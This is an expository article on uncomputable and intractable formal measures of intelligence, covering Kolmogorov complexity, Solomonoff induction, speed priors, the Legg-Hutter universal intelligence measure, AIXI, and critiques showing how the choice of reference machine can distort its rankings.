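# Uncomputable and intractable formal measures of intelligence and agency

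## What makes a measure uncomputable or intractable

A formal measure of intelligence or agency is a mathematical definition that assigns a score to anything that acts, such as an animal, a chess program or a robot. Psychologists score people relative to other people, as IQ tests do. This works badly for machines, which differ from one another far more than people do and change every year, so since about 2000 several researchers have looked for absolute definitions based on probability theory and the theory of computation. The best known, from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. It grew out of AIXI, Hutter's earlier description of an ideal agent. Others have since defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, or have called a system an agent when its behavior is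 best described in terms of goals.

Because they are so general, some formal definitions of intelligence and agency contain a quantity that is uncomputable, meaning that no program can return its correct value for every input, however long it runs. Others contain a quantity that is intractable, meaning that a program could compute it in principle but would need too much time or memory in practice. Anyone who wants an actual number has to substitute something else, such as a sample of environments, a file compressor or a set of puzzles, and then ask whether the substitute still measures the same thing. How bad the substitution is depends on which kind of uncomputability is involved.

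### Agents, environments and rewards

Most of the definitions use a model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent chooses an action, and the environment, which is whatever receives the action, returns an observation and a reward, a number indicating how good the agent's situation is. Then the agent acts again. Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop with a game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is one dollar or zero.

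A policy is a rule that determines the agent's next action, or the probability of each possible action, from everything that has happened so far. With fair coins, always guessing 1 wins half the time, while always guessing 0 and always guessing 2 each win a quarter of the time. With heavily biased coins, the best guess may be different, and over a long game a policy that counts past tosses will beat one that ignores them.

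Skill at one game is weak evidence of general ability, so a general score has to combine many environments. There are infinitely many, and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Ordinary IQ tests rely on the same principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Weighting environments by simplicity requires a numerical measure of simplicity.

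### Kolmogorov complexity

The usual choice is Kolmogorov complexity. Fix a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program. It serves as the reference machine, and choosing it amounts to choosing a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ on that machine:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, |p| : U(p) = x \,\}$$

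A string of a trillion zeros has very low complexity, because a short program can print 0 a trillion times in a loop. A trillion coin tosses, recorded as 0s and 1s, almost certainly have a complexity of about a trillion bits, meaning that no program that prints them is much shorter than one that quotes the string in full. This is because there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-c}$ programs shorter than $n-c$ bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in $2^c$ has a program that saves more than $c$ bits. For $c = 7$, that is under 1% of strings (Shen, 2015, *Around Kolmogorov complexity*).

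*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes *K* as the limit, up to a constant, on how far any computable method can compress data.

*K* cannot be computed in the obvious way, by running every program up to about the length of $x$ and keeping the shortest one that outputs $x$. Some of those programs never halt, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine which ones. Showing that every other method also fails requires a proof by contradiction.

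No program can compute *K*. Suppose a 10,000-bit program did. We could wrap it in a loop that goes through all strings in order of length, computes *K* for each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds one million. The loop might add a few hundred bits, and the number one million takes 20 more. Strings this complex exist, since only finitely many programs have a million bits or fewer, so the loop eventually prints some string $s$ with $K(s)$ above one million. But a program of fewer than 11,000 bits has just printed $s$, so $K(s)$ must also be below 11,000, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for a program of any length, because a threshold of $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down, and a large enough threshold will exceed the length of the whole program. Shen compares this argument to the Berry paradox, which concerns the smallest number that no phrase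 of twelve words can define, even though a phrase of twelve words then defines it.

*How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) proves that no program can give correct values of Kolmogorov complexity for infinitely many strings and no output for the rest. This is a stronger result than showing that no program can compute it for every string. It may still be possible to determine individual values, especially for some short strings.

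Complexity is uncomputable, and large lower bounds on it are also unprovable. Gregory Chaitin showed that for any formal theory whose theorems are all true, there is a limit on the values of *n* for which the theory can prove a statement of the form "the complexity of this string is greater than *n*". Shen puts this limit at no more than roughly 100,000 for most natural choices of theory and machine. The result of a million coin tosses has a complexity above 100,000 with overwhelming probability, but standard set theory cannot prove that it does.

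### The reference machine and the universal prior

Since *K* counts the length of programs, it depends on the language. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Take two reference machines, $U$ and $V$, and write an interpreter for $V$ that runs on $U$. Put this interpreter in front of any program for $V$ and the result is a program for $U$ with the same output. Therefore

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

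where $c$ is the length of the interpreter. Shen compares the trick to a self-extracting archive, which carries its own decompression program. The constant is the same for every string, so for long and complex strings it hardly matters.

For short strings, the constant $c$ in the invariance theorem can matter more than anything else. If $c$ is 100 bits in both directions, and two strings have complexities of 30 and 50 on one machine, the theorem permits another machine on which they have complexities of 120 and 40. Legg and Hutter expect the constant to be small for reasonable machines. Vitányi is more concerned about such constants. He examines a popular method that estimates the complexity of very short strings from the outputs of small Turing machines. Those complexities are below about 20 bits, while he puts the constant in the theorem behind the method at far more than 100, because it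 includes the length of a complicated decoder. He also points out that the invariance theorem holds only for universal machines that theorists call optimal, and that some universal machines are not. For example, a machine that accepts only programs written out twice is still universal, but it doubles every complexity, so its difference from an optimal machine grows beyond any constant.

*K* can be used to define a universal prior, a probability distribution over all computable hypotheses that gives each one some weight, and more to those with short programs. The standard version gives an environment $\mu$ the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. To see why, suppose the reference machine is fed random bits from a fair coin. The chance that the first ten tosses spell out a particular 10-bit program is 1 in 1,024, and each extra bit of program length halves the chance. No program may be the beginning of a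 longer one, because the same tosses would then count twice and the weights could add up to more than 1. Measures of intelligence use the version of *K* with this restriction. The uncomputability proof still works for this version, but it needs a few extra bits to mark where the number ends.

Ray Solomonoff had this idea in the 1960s, as a theory of prediction. His prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the reference machine, fed with coin tosses, prints something that begins with $x$:

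$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

In theory, Solomonoff's method predicts extremely well. If a predictor that already knows the true probabilities makes $E$ errors, Solomonoff's method makes $E$ plus on the order of $\sqrt{E}$ errors (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*). But each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so the choice of machine can greatly affect that weight. A 100-bit change in length, which may fall within the invariance theorem's constant, changes the weight by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

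### Four grades of computability

Neither *K* nor *M* is computable, but some related quantities are even further from being computable. Logicians rank such quantities using the arithmetical hierarchy, and four grades are enough here.

| Grade | What a program can deliver | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | The value, to any precision one asks for, and then a halt | Expected winnings in the coin game |
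| Approachable from one side | Guesses that only fall, or only rise, towards the value | $K(x)$ from above, $M(x)$ from below |
| Limit computable | Guesses that may go up and down but settle in the end, with no sign of when | The probability *M* gives to the next bit |
| Beyond limit computable | No procedure whose guesses settle for every input | *M* without the programs that print only finitely many bits |

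*K* can be approximated from above by running all the candidate programs side by side, a step at a time, and recording the length of the shortest one so far that has output $x$. This length never rises and eventually reaches the true value, but nobody can tell when, because a shorter program may still be running. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that anyone can establish an upper bound by exhibiting a program, but in general nobody can certify that it is the shortest. *M* can be approximated from below by adding each program's weight to a running total when it finishes printing $x$, so the total never falls.

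The probability of the next bit is a ratio of two such totals, $M(x1)/M(x)$. The estimates of both totals increase over time, but at different rates, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall before it converges. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares the procedure to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any point to give a preliminary answer. The answer is close to correct if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

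A reasonable change to a measure can leave it not even limit computable. Some programs print a few bits and then compute forever without printing another, so someone who wants to predict endless sequences might remove them from *M*. In their paper on Solomonoff induction, Leike and Hutter prove that, for at least one universal machine, the remaining mixture is not limit computable. Exact AIXI is not limit computable either, but a version that accepts nearly optimal actions is.

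Approximating scores from below can rank two agents wrongly, even when both estimates are valid lower bounds that never fall. Suppose that agents *A* and *B* face only two environments. *A* earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and *B* earns the reverse. After a month of searching, the shortest known programs for the two environments have 40 and 45 bits, so the first environment counts 32 times as much as the second. In units of $2^{-45}$, *A* scores 28.9 and *B* scores 4.1. The next day, the search finds a 35-bit program for the second environment, which raises its weight from 1 unit to 1,024. *A* now scores 131.2 and *B* scores 924.8, so the earlier ranking was wrong.

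Proving that *A* outscores *B* requires a lower bound on *A*'s score that exceeds an upper bound on *B*'s, but approximation from below gives only lower bounds. A known margin of error would give both. If *A* and *B* had estimated scores of 0.62 and 0.55, each correct to within 0.03, *A* would score at least 0.59 and *B* at most 0.58. Kolmogorov complexity has no such margin. Vitányi shows that for any number of steps and any error tolerance, the estimate is off by more than that tolerance for infinitely many strings.

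### The cost of running time

Intractability is a separate defect from uncomputability. Perfect play at chess is computable, since a program could expand every line of play to its end, but no computer could finish. Another example is 3-SAT, a standard problem in the theory of computation. The input is a list of conditions on $n$ true-or-false variables, each involving three of them, and the question is whether some assignment satisfies every condition. Trying all assignments takes $2^n$ attempts, which for 100 variables would take about 40 trillion years at a billion attempts a second.

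Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time entirely. A very short program that takes a million years to answer counts as a fine description, which *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) gives as the practical objection to it. The standard repair is due to Leonid Levin. In Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper that first appeared in 1984, the definition charges a program for its length plus the logarithm of its running time $t$:

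$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, |p| + \log t(p,x) \,\}$$

With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the running time adds as much to the total as one more bit of program. A million years at a billion steps a second adds about 75 bits. Including the running time also makes the minimum total computable. A program that contains $x$ and simply prints it gives an upper bound on this minimum. Any other program can be stopped once its total exceeds the bound, without determining whether it would ever halt.

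Listing all the strings with a *Kt* of $n$ bits still takes on the order of $2^n$ steps. Levin also showed that a search in order of *Kt* solves any problem whose solutions are quick to check, in a time within a constant factor of the fastest possible method. That constant can be very large. The search gives a 50-bit program about $2^{-50}$ of the running time, so it takes around $10^{15}$ times as long as that program would on its own.

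The same penalty for running time turns Solomonoff's prior into a speed prior, which divides each program's weight by its running time. A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps then counts for about a third as much as a 25-bit program that needs 10, whereas under *M* it would count for 32 times as much. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first speed prior in 2002, and Filan, Hutter and Leike added a variant in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016). The variant still predicts well. Its extra loss over $n$ predictions is at most of the order of $\sqrt{n \log n}$ when the true probabilities are easy to estimate. Both priors are computable, but Schmidhuber's takes exponential time and the variant takes doubly exponential time, of the order of $2^{2^n}$, which has 309 digits for $n = 10$. Filan and colleagues also proved that no method computes either prior in polynomial time,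 the usual standard for a practical algorithm, so both priors are intractable.

Trading uncomputability for intractability can still be worthwhile, because a better algorithm sometimes removes intractability but can never remove uncomputability. The proof that *K* is uncomputable applies to every possible program. Many claims of intractability have weaker support: nobody has found a fast algorithm, and a conjecture that most experts believe implies that none exists. One such conjecture is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero.

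In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that the exponential time hypothesis is false. OpenAI's algorithm decides 3-SAT, and its variants with longer conditions, in about $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, so the factor multiplying $n$ in the exponent shrinks towards zero, though very slowly. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow set out the consequences in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Many other hardness results relied on the hypothesis, including lower bounds on the time it takes to find large groups of mutually connected points in a network. They no longer have that support, though they may still be true. The algorithm does not improve on the best methods for the Traveling Salesman problem, which still take roughly $2^n$ steps.

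OpenAI's algorithm did not make 3-SAT any easier to solve on a real computer either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every assignment. Even the faster of its two versions tries every assignment on all inputs with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that any computer could hold in memory.

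## The universal intelligence measure and its reference machine

Legg and Hutter collected well-known definitions of human intelligence and condensed what they had in common into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula translates this statement into mathematics part by part, and each part required a decision that the statement leaves open. The decision about how to weight the environments has caused most of the problems since.

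### From a sentence to a formula

The measure depends only on an agent's policy, written $\pi$. A person pressing buttons has a policy, and so does an impossibly large table of prepared answers. Legg and Hutter accept that the table is intelligent if it performs well in many environments.

The agent is given its goals through rewards. A goal built into the agent would restrict it to one task, and a goal explained in words would exclude dogs, cats and most machines. Animal trainers avoid both problems by rewarding the behavior they want, and Legg and Hutter do the same. The agent always tries to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it.

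The "ability to achieve" goals then becomes expected total reward, but totals depend on when one stops counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and earns 1.0 per cycle from then on. After 100 cycles the first has about 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 cycles the second leads by 936 to 900. The usual remedy shrinks each reward by a constant factor for every cycle of delay, which in effect limits how far ahead the agent plans. For every such limit, some task needs a longer view: looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter avoid the factor by admitting only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is then simply

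$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \cdots\,]$$

where $r_i$ is the reward in cycle $i$ and $\mathbf{E}$ is the expected value.

The "wide range" is every environment of this kind whose probabilities a program can compute. An environment that tosses fair coins qualifies, because a program can compute the probability of heads even though it cannot predict the toss. Legg and Hutter leave out uncomputable environments because no computer could run them as a test, and because most possible environments have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. They add that a program could simulate every physical law found so far.

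Legg and Hutter weight each environment $\mu$ by the universal prior, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment's index in a list of all computable environments. A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult. For example, one with an elaborate pattern is trivially easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter use complexity because they want the average to favor agents that apply Occam's razor.

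Legg and Hutter give the example of a questioner who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note, and one who says no loses it. By the thirteenth note a sensible player has settled on yes, but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, so they want a measure that on average rewards betting on simple patterns, even if the bet sometimes goes wrong.

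*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

Put together, the pieces give the universal intelligence of an agent:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of admissible environments. The weights add up to at most 1, as do the rewards in each environment, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

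### Three environments and two agents

This example includes only three environments, *A*, *B* and *C*, whose shortest programs are 3, 5 and 10 bits long. A generalist agent scores 0.6 in each, while a specialist scores perfectly in *C* and close to zero in *A* and *B*.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Generalist earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
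| *B* | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| *C* | 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Score | | | 0.0943 | 0.0166 |

The generalist scores more than five times as high as the specialist. The specialist's perfect record in *C* adds less than 0.001 to its total because *C* has 1/128 the weight of *A*.

On a different reference machine, *C* could have the 3-bit program and *A* the 10-bit one. Both agents would behave exactly as before. The generalist would still score 0.0943, but the specialist would now score 0.1282, even though its plain average over the three environments is 0.4 and the generalist's is 0.6. The two program lengths change by seven bits each, which is small compared with the constants that the invariance theorem allows.

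### How simple agents compare

Nobody can compute the scores, so Legg and Hutter instead argued for how a few simple agents should rank. They ranked an agent that acts at random lowest, leaving aside agents that try to fail. It does well where every action brings reward, but it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern. A basic learner ranks above it. This agent keeps a table of how much reward followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise.

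The basic learner cannot connect an action with the one before it. Legg and Hutter show this with an environment that offers two actions, up and down. In cycle $k$, the agent receives a reward of $2^{-k}$ if its last two actions were different and nothing if they were the same. The best policy is to alternate, but the basic learner cannot find it. A second learner, whose table takes account of the last two actions, observations and rewards, finds it.

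The second learner also has a weakness, which is that it considers only the next reward. In an environment modelled on a playground slide, an agent at the bottom can rest, which gives a reward of $2^{-k-4}$ in cycle $k$, or climb, which gives none. At the top, every action makes it slide down, which gives a reward of $2^{-k}$. Over two cycles starting at cycle $k$, resting twice gives about $0.09 \times 2^{-k}$, while climbing and then sliding gives $0.5 \times 2^{-k}$, more than five times as much. The second learner still stays at the bottom, apart from occasional random climbs. A third learner climbs because it adds up its estimates of the next two rewards.

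IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ranks below even the basic learner. It gets high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight, and in other environments Deep Blue misses regularities that the basic learner would pick up. Legg and Hutter think this ranking is right, because Deep Blue would be useless if someone changed the rules of chess. They are less sure how people would rank. A human would do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so some learning algorithms might score nearly as high.

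These orderings are plausible but unproven. The second learner has a bigger table to fill than the basic learner, so it may learn more slowly where the basic table would have been enough. It also has little time to catch up, because the first ten cycles of the alternating environment contain over 99% of the available reward. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, argues more generally that lucky early choices in simple environments may count for more than good decisions in very difficult ones. Legg and Hutter say that the order of more complex agents is usually hard to establish.

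### AIXI as the top of the scale

A weighted sum over environments can also be read as a single environment. Suppose someone draws an environment at random, using the weights as probabilities, and puts the agent into it without saying which one it is. The agent then faces the universal mixture, written $\xi$:

$$\xi = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu$$

Its expected reward in $\xi$ is exactly its universal intelligence. AIXI is the policy with the highest value:

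$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_\pi \Upsilon(\pi) = \arg\max_\pi V_\xi^\pi$$

AIXI has the maximum score on the universal intelligence measure by definition. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to fit AIXI.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes out AIXI's choice in cycle $k$ in one line, for an agent that lives for $m$ cycles:

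$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left(r_k + \cdots + r_m\right) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-|q|}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program $q$ that, given the agent's actions, reproduces the observations and rewards so far and then produces one particular future. Each program is weighted by $2^{-|q|}$. AIXI learns only by excluding programs that contradict anything the agent has seen. The bracket adds up the rewards in that future. AIXI plans using the alternating sums and maxima, much as a chess program searches for its best move by examining the possible replies and its own best move after each one. However, AIXI averages over the replies instead of assuming the worst.

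Suppose only two programs, of 10 and 12 bits, are consistent with what AIXI has observed so far. The shorter one gets four times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI gives it a probability of 0.8. If going left yields a reward of 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer one, and going right yields 0.5 under both, AIXI goes left, because the expected reward is 0.8 rather than 0.5.

The definition does not depend on rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories and shows that a best policy still exists if the function is continuous. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents the Legg-Hutter score, with AIXI as its upper bound, and says the main difficulty is that neither is computable.

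Programs can nevertheless score arbitrarily close to AIXI. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this with a table that lists what AIXI would do in its first $k$ cycles. If $k$ is large enough, later rewards hardly matter, and a program that reads from the table scores almost the same as AIXI. Such a table exists for every $k$, but the proof gives no method for filling it in.

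### Rigging the reference machine

Legg and Hutter describe their measure as unbiased. An ordinary intelligence test reflects the culture of the people who wrote it and the abilities they value. The universal measure relies instead on computation, and every model of computation proposed so far can compute the same things. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of two agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machine is simple, and they found that the choice among natural reference machines did not much affect the order of their simple agents.

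Hibbard proved that the measure needs some such restriction. For any environment, he constructs a reference machine that gives it a weight of 0.5 and all other environments together less than 0.01. If the environment is chess, for example, the one-bit program "1" runs chess on the new machine. Programs that start with between one and seven 0s followed by a 1 never halt, and a program that starts with eight 0s runs whatever follows on the old machine. The new machine is still universal because it can run every old program with eight 0s added in front.

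On this machine an agent's score is half its value at chess, plus less than 0.01 from all other environments combined. An agent that always earns the maximum at chess therefore scores at least 0.5, even if it can do nothing else. Mastering everything except chess yields less than 0.01 if the agent earns nothing at chess, so Deep Blue would easily outscore the basic learner.

This construction also works against AIXI. Hibbard describes an environment that contains a table of AIXI's possible behavior in its first $n$ cycles. The environment gives AIXI no reward in any of those cycles and gives some other agent the maximum reward every time. If this environment has half the weight, the other agent can outscore AIXI. This does not contradict AIXI's maximum score, which holds only if the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI.

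### Why prediction escapes and action does not

The choice of machine does much less harm in pure prediction. *Realism about the external world* (2026) states the relevant fact about Solomonoff's prior. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there are positive constants $c$ and $C$ such that

$$c \cdot M_U(x) \le M_V(x) \le C \cdot M_U(x)$$

for every string $x$. As a result, when Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of bits, a change of machine alters the number of mistakes by at most a constant. A bad machine may make the method start with a foolish hypothesis, but the next bit arrives whatever the method predicted, and enough bits will refute the hypothesis.

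An agent sees only the results of its own actions. If its prior leads it to believe that opening a certain door is fatal, it never opens the door and never finds out whether the belief is true. Leike and Hutter based two constructions on this observation, and both produce legitimate universal priors.

The indifference prior works for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles and two possible actions. Every program on the new reference machine starts with a key of $m$ bits. In each cycle where the key has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment. All keys are equally long, so they have the same weight. In each cycle, half the weight is on keys that keep the agent's action and half on keys that swap it, so the environment receives the same mixture of actions whatever the agent does. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward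 and is optimal.

Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural. It has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and a longer agent lifetime would require a new machine. Their second construction avoids these defects.

### The dogmatic prior

For any policy $\pi$ that a program can follow, such as "do nothing", Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that gives the same observations and rewards with the same probabilities as the universal mixture $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. From the first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call going to hell.

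Next, choose a small number $\varepsilon$ and combine the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the punishing environment gets a weight of 0.5 and the original mixture gets 0.005. The weights need not add up to 1. The new mixture is still universal because $\xi$ gives every environment a positive weight, which stays positive when multiplied by 0.005.

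An agent that uses this prior starts out 100 times as confident in $\nu$ as in $\xi$. This ratio stays the same as long as the agent follows $\pi$, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ then make the same predictions. After a million cycles of doing nothing, the agent still assigns a probability of $0.5/0.505$, or about 0.9901, to $\nu$ and about 0.0099 to $\xi$.

Now the agent considers departing from $\pi$. Let $v$ be the reward it expects from following $\pi$ under the original mixture, and suppose $v$ is greater than 0.01.

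| | Probability | Value of following $\pi$ | Value of departing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing environment $\nu$ | 0.9901 | $v$ | 0 |
| Original mixture $\xi$ | 0.0099 | $v$ | at most 1 |
| Expected value | | $v$, above 0.01 | at most 0.0099 |

Following $\pi$ is worth $v$ in both rows, since $\nu$ copies $\xi$. Departing from $\pi$ earns nothing in the first row and at most 1 in the second, so its expected value is at most $0.0099 \times 1$, which is less than 0.01. AIXI therefore follows $\pi$, and departs only if the value it expects from following $\pi$ falls to about 0.01 or below. A smaller $\varepsilon$ lowers this threshold.

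AIXI correctly maximises expected reward under a prior that satisfies the definition of universality, but its behaviour can still look very foolish. Suppose an agent earns 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ is a policy that gets only every third bit right. Then $\pi$ earns an average of 1/3, far above 0.01, so AIXI follows it and does worse than someone guessing at random. The only exception Leike and Hutter give for this task is an agent that maximises only the next reward, because the threat of later punishment cannot deter it.

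The same trick undermines the intelligence measure itself. Leike and Hutter draw three conclusions, each of which holds for any margin $\varepsilon$, however small.

An AIXI with the wrong prior can score within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest score any policy gets. This happens when a dogmatic prior makes AIXI imitate a program that does almost as badly as possible on the original measure.

Someone can also keep AIXI the same and choose the measure's weights to give it a low score. For example, an environment with weight 0.99 could give zero reward forever to any agent that starts with the same action as AIXI, and the maximum reward forever to any other agent. AIXI would then score at most 0.01, while the best agents would score at least 0.99. In a similar example with a weight of 0.999, every policy scores either below 0.001 or above 0.999, depending only on its first action.

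For any $\varepsilon > 0$, every computable policy scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum under some universal prior. Leike and Hutter point out that this includes the policy of doing nothing.

Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore doesn't distinguish it from other agents. For any two policies that differ, there is an environment that leads both to a point where they choose different actions, then gives one a reward of 1 forever and the other 0. The same argument applies to the simple learners above, so some environment favors the basic learner over its successors. Ranking them requires weighting the environments, and the weights depend on the reference machine.

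Legg and Hutter had also cited a proof that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can. The proof applies to restricted classes of environments. Leike and Hutter note that it does not cover the class of all computable environments, because no policy converges to optimal performance in every one of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that a bad universal prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence until someone finds a new argument for its optimality.

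### The weight of simple environments

Even a reference machine that seems unbiased gives most of the weight to short programs. Alexander (2019) objects in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

The figure of 100 is only illustrative, because complex environments have little weight individually but are very numerous, and their combined weight depends on the machine. Hibbard gives a version that holds for every machine. For any margin of error, however small, a finite set of environments determines an agent's score to within that margin. This is true because the weights have a finite total, so it also holds for any other measure that gives infinitely many environments positive weights with a finite total, whatever it uses in place of Kolmogorov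 complexity.

Hibbard also questions whether short programs deserve the extra weight. Occam's razor justifies favoring them in Solomonoff's theory of prediction, where programs serve as answers. An intelligence test uses programs as questions, and longer programs pose harder questions, which arguably should count for more. This objection is weakened by the fact that a short program can set a very hard task. For example, a few lines of code can multiply two huge random primes and reward the agent for factoring the product. However, the weights don't distinguish such programs from short programs that any agent could handle.

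Alexander's own proposal compares agents in pairs instead of giving them numerical scores. He treats environments as voters, each voting for whichever agent earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. If the number of voters is finite, Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that any voting system meeting a few reasonable conditions has a dictator, which here would be a single environment that decides every comparison. That environment would be a poor test, because for any agent there is another that ignores its observations, replays a fixed list of actions and earns exactly the same reward there.

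With infinitely many environments as voters, a free ultrafilter avoids this problem. It is a rule that determines which sets of environments count as a winning majority. Any set that contains a winning set also wins, the overlap of two winning sets wins, and for every set, either it or its complement wins, but not both. No single environment wins alone, so no finite set wins either. The simplest million environments therefore have no influence on which agent counts as more intelligent, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure gives the simplest environments the most weight.

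Alexander's comparisons are transitive, so if *A* beats *B* and *B* beats *C*, then *A* beats *C*. Comparisons based on numerical scores, such as Legg and Hutter's, are always transitive, but other pairwise comparisons may not be. He also proves a result about teams that act like their first member if the first observation is an even number and like their second member if it is odd. If each member of one team beats the corresponding member of another, the first team beats the second. He leaves open whether this holds for Legg and Hutter's measure. It might fail for a measure that adds up rewards, because a team's first member could win overall through huge gains in environments where the first observation is odd, and in those environments the team acts like its second member.

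Nobody can carry out the comparison, because it relies on a free ultrafilter, and logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that nobody can exhibit one. Alexander says that his comparisons are useless for concrete computation and that Legg and Hutter's measure is more tractable. His results also depend on the choice of ultrafilter, just as Legg and Hutter's depend on the choice of reference machine.

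### Natural machines, training and the gold standard

An obvious objection to all these constructions is that nobody would use such a machine. In *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a LessWrong discussion of the dogmatic prior, one participant suggests using an ordinary programming language such as C++ with nothing strange added. Others share the intuition that this would avoid the problem, but one of them points out that this intuition is not a proof. Experiments on a sampled version of the score can test how much the choice of machine matters for particular agents, but they cannot define a natural machine.

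Attempts to define a natural reference machine have failed so far. Markus Müller considered universal machines that simulate one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, and found that this process has no stable long-run distribution over machines. Another idea is to accept only machines with short interpreters to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter reply that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

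A limit on interpreter length might not exclude the dogmatic prior unless the limit is extremely strict. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, running the standard machine on the dogmatic one takes only 7 extra bits. The interpreter for running the dogmatic machine on the standard one has to include a description of the policy, but "do nothing" has a very short description. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that if some class of machines is especially suited to induction, that class cannot allow arbitrary weights.

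Hibbard would rather give up some generality. He first considers giving equal weight to all environments with the same finite number of internal states, and proves that this fails. If the environments can never return to an earlier state, agents can't use past behavior to predict the future, so learning is useless and every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. Some bias towards predictable environments is therefore necessary. Hibbard proposes environments written in an ordinary programming language, with numerical observations and actions and with both a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum stops a few tiny programs from dominating the score, and the numerical operations make the environments more like the physical world. The resulting measure is usable, but its designers deliberately choose its bias, which Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid.

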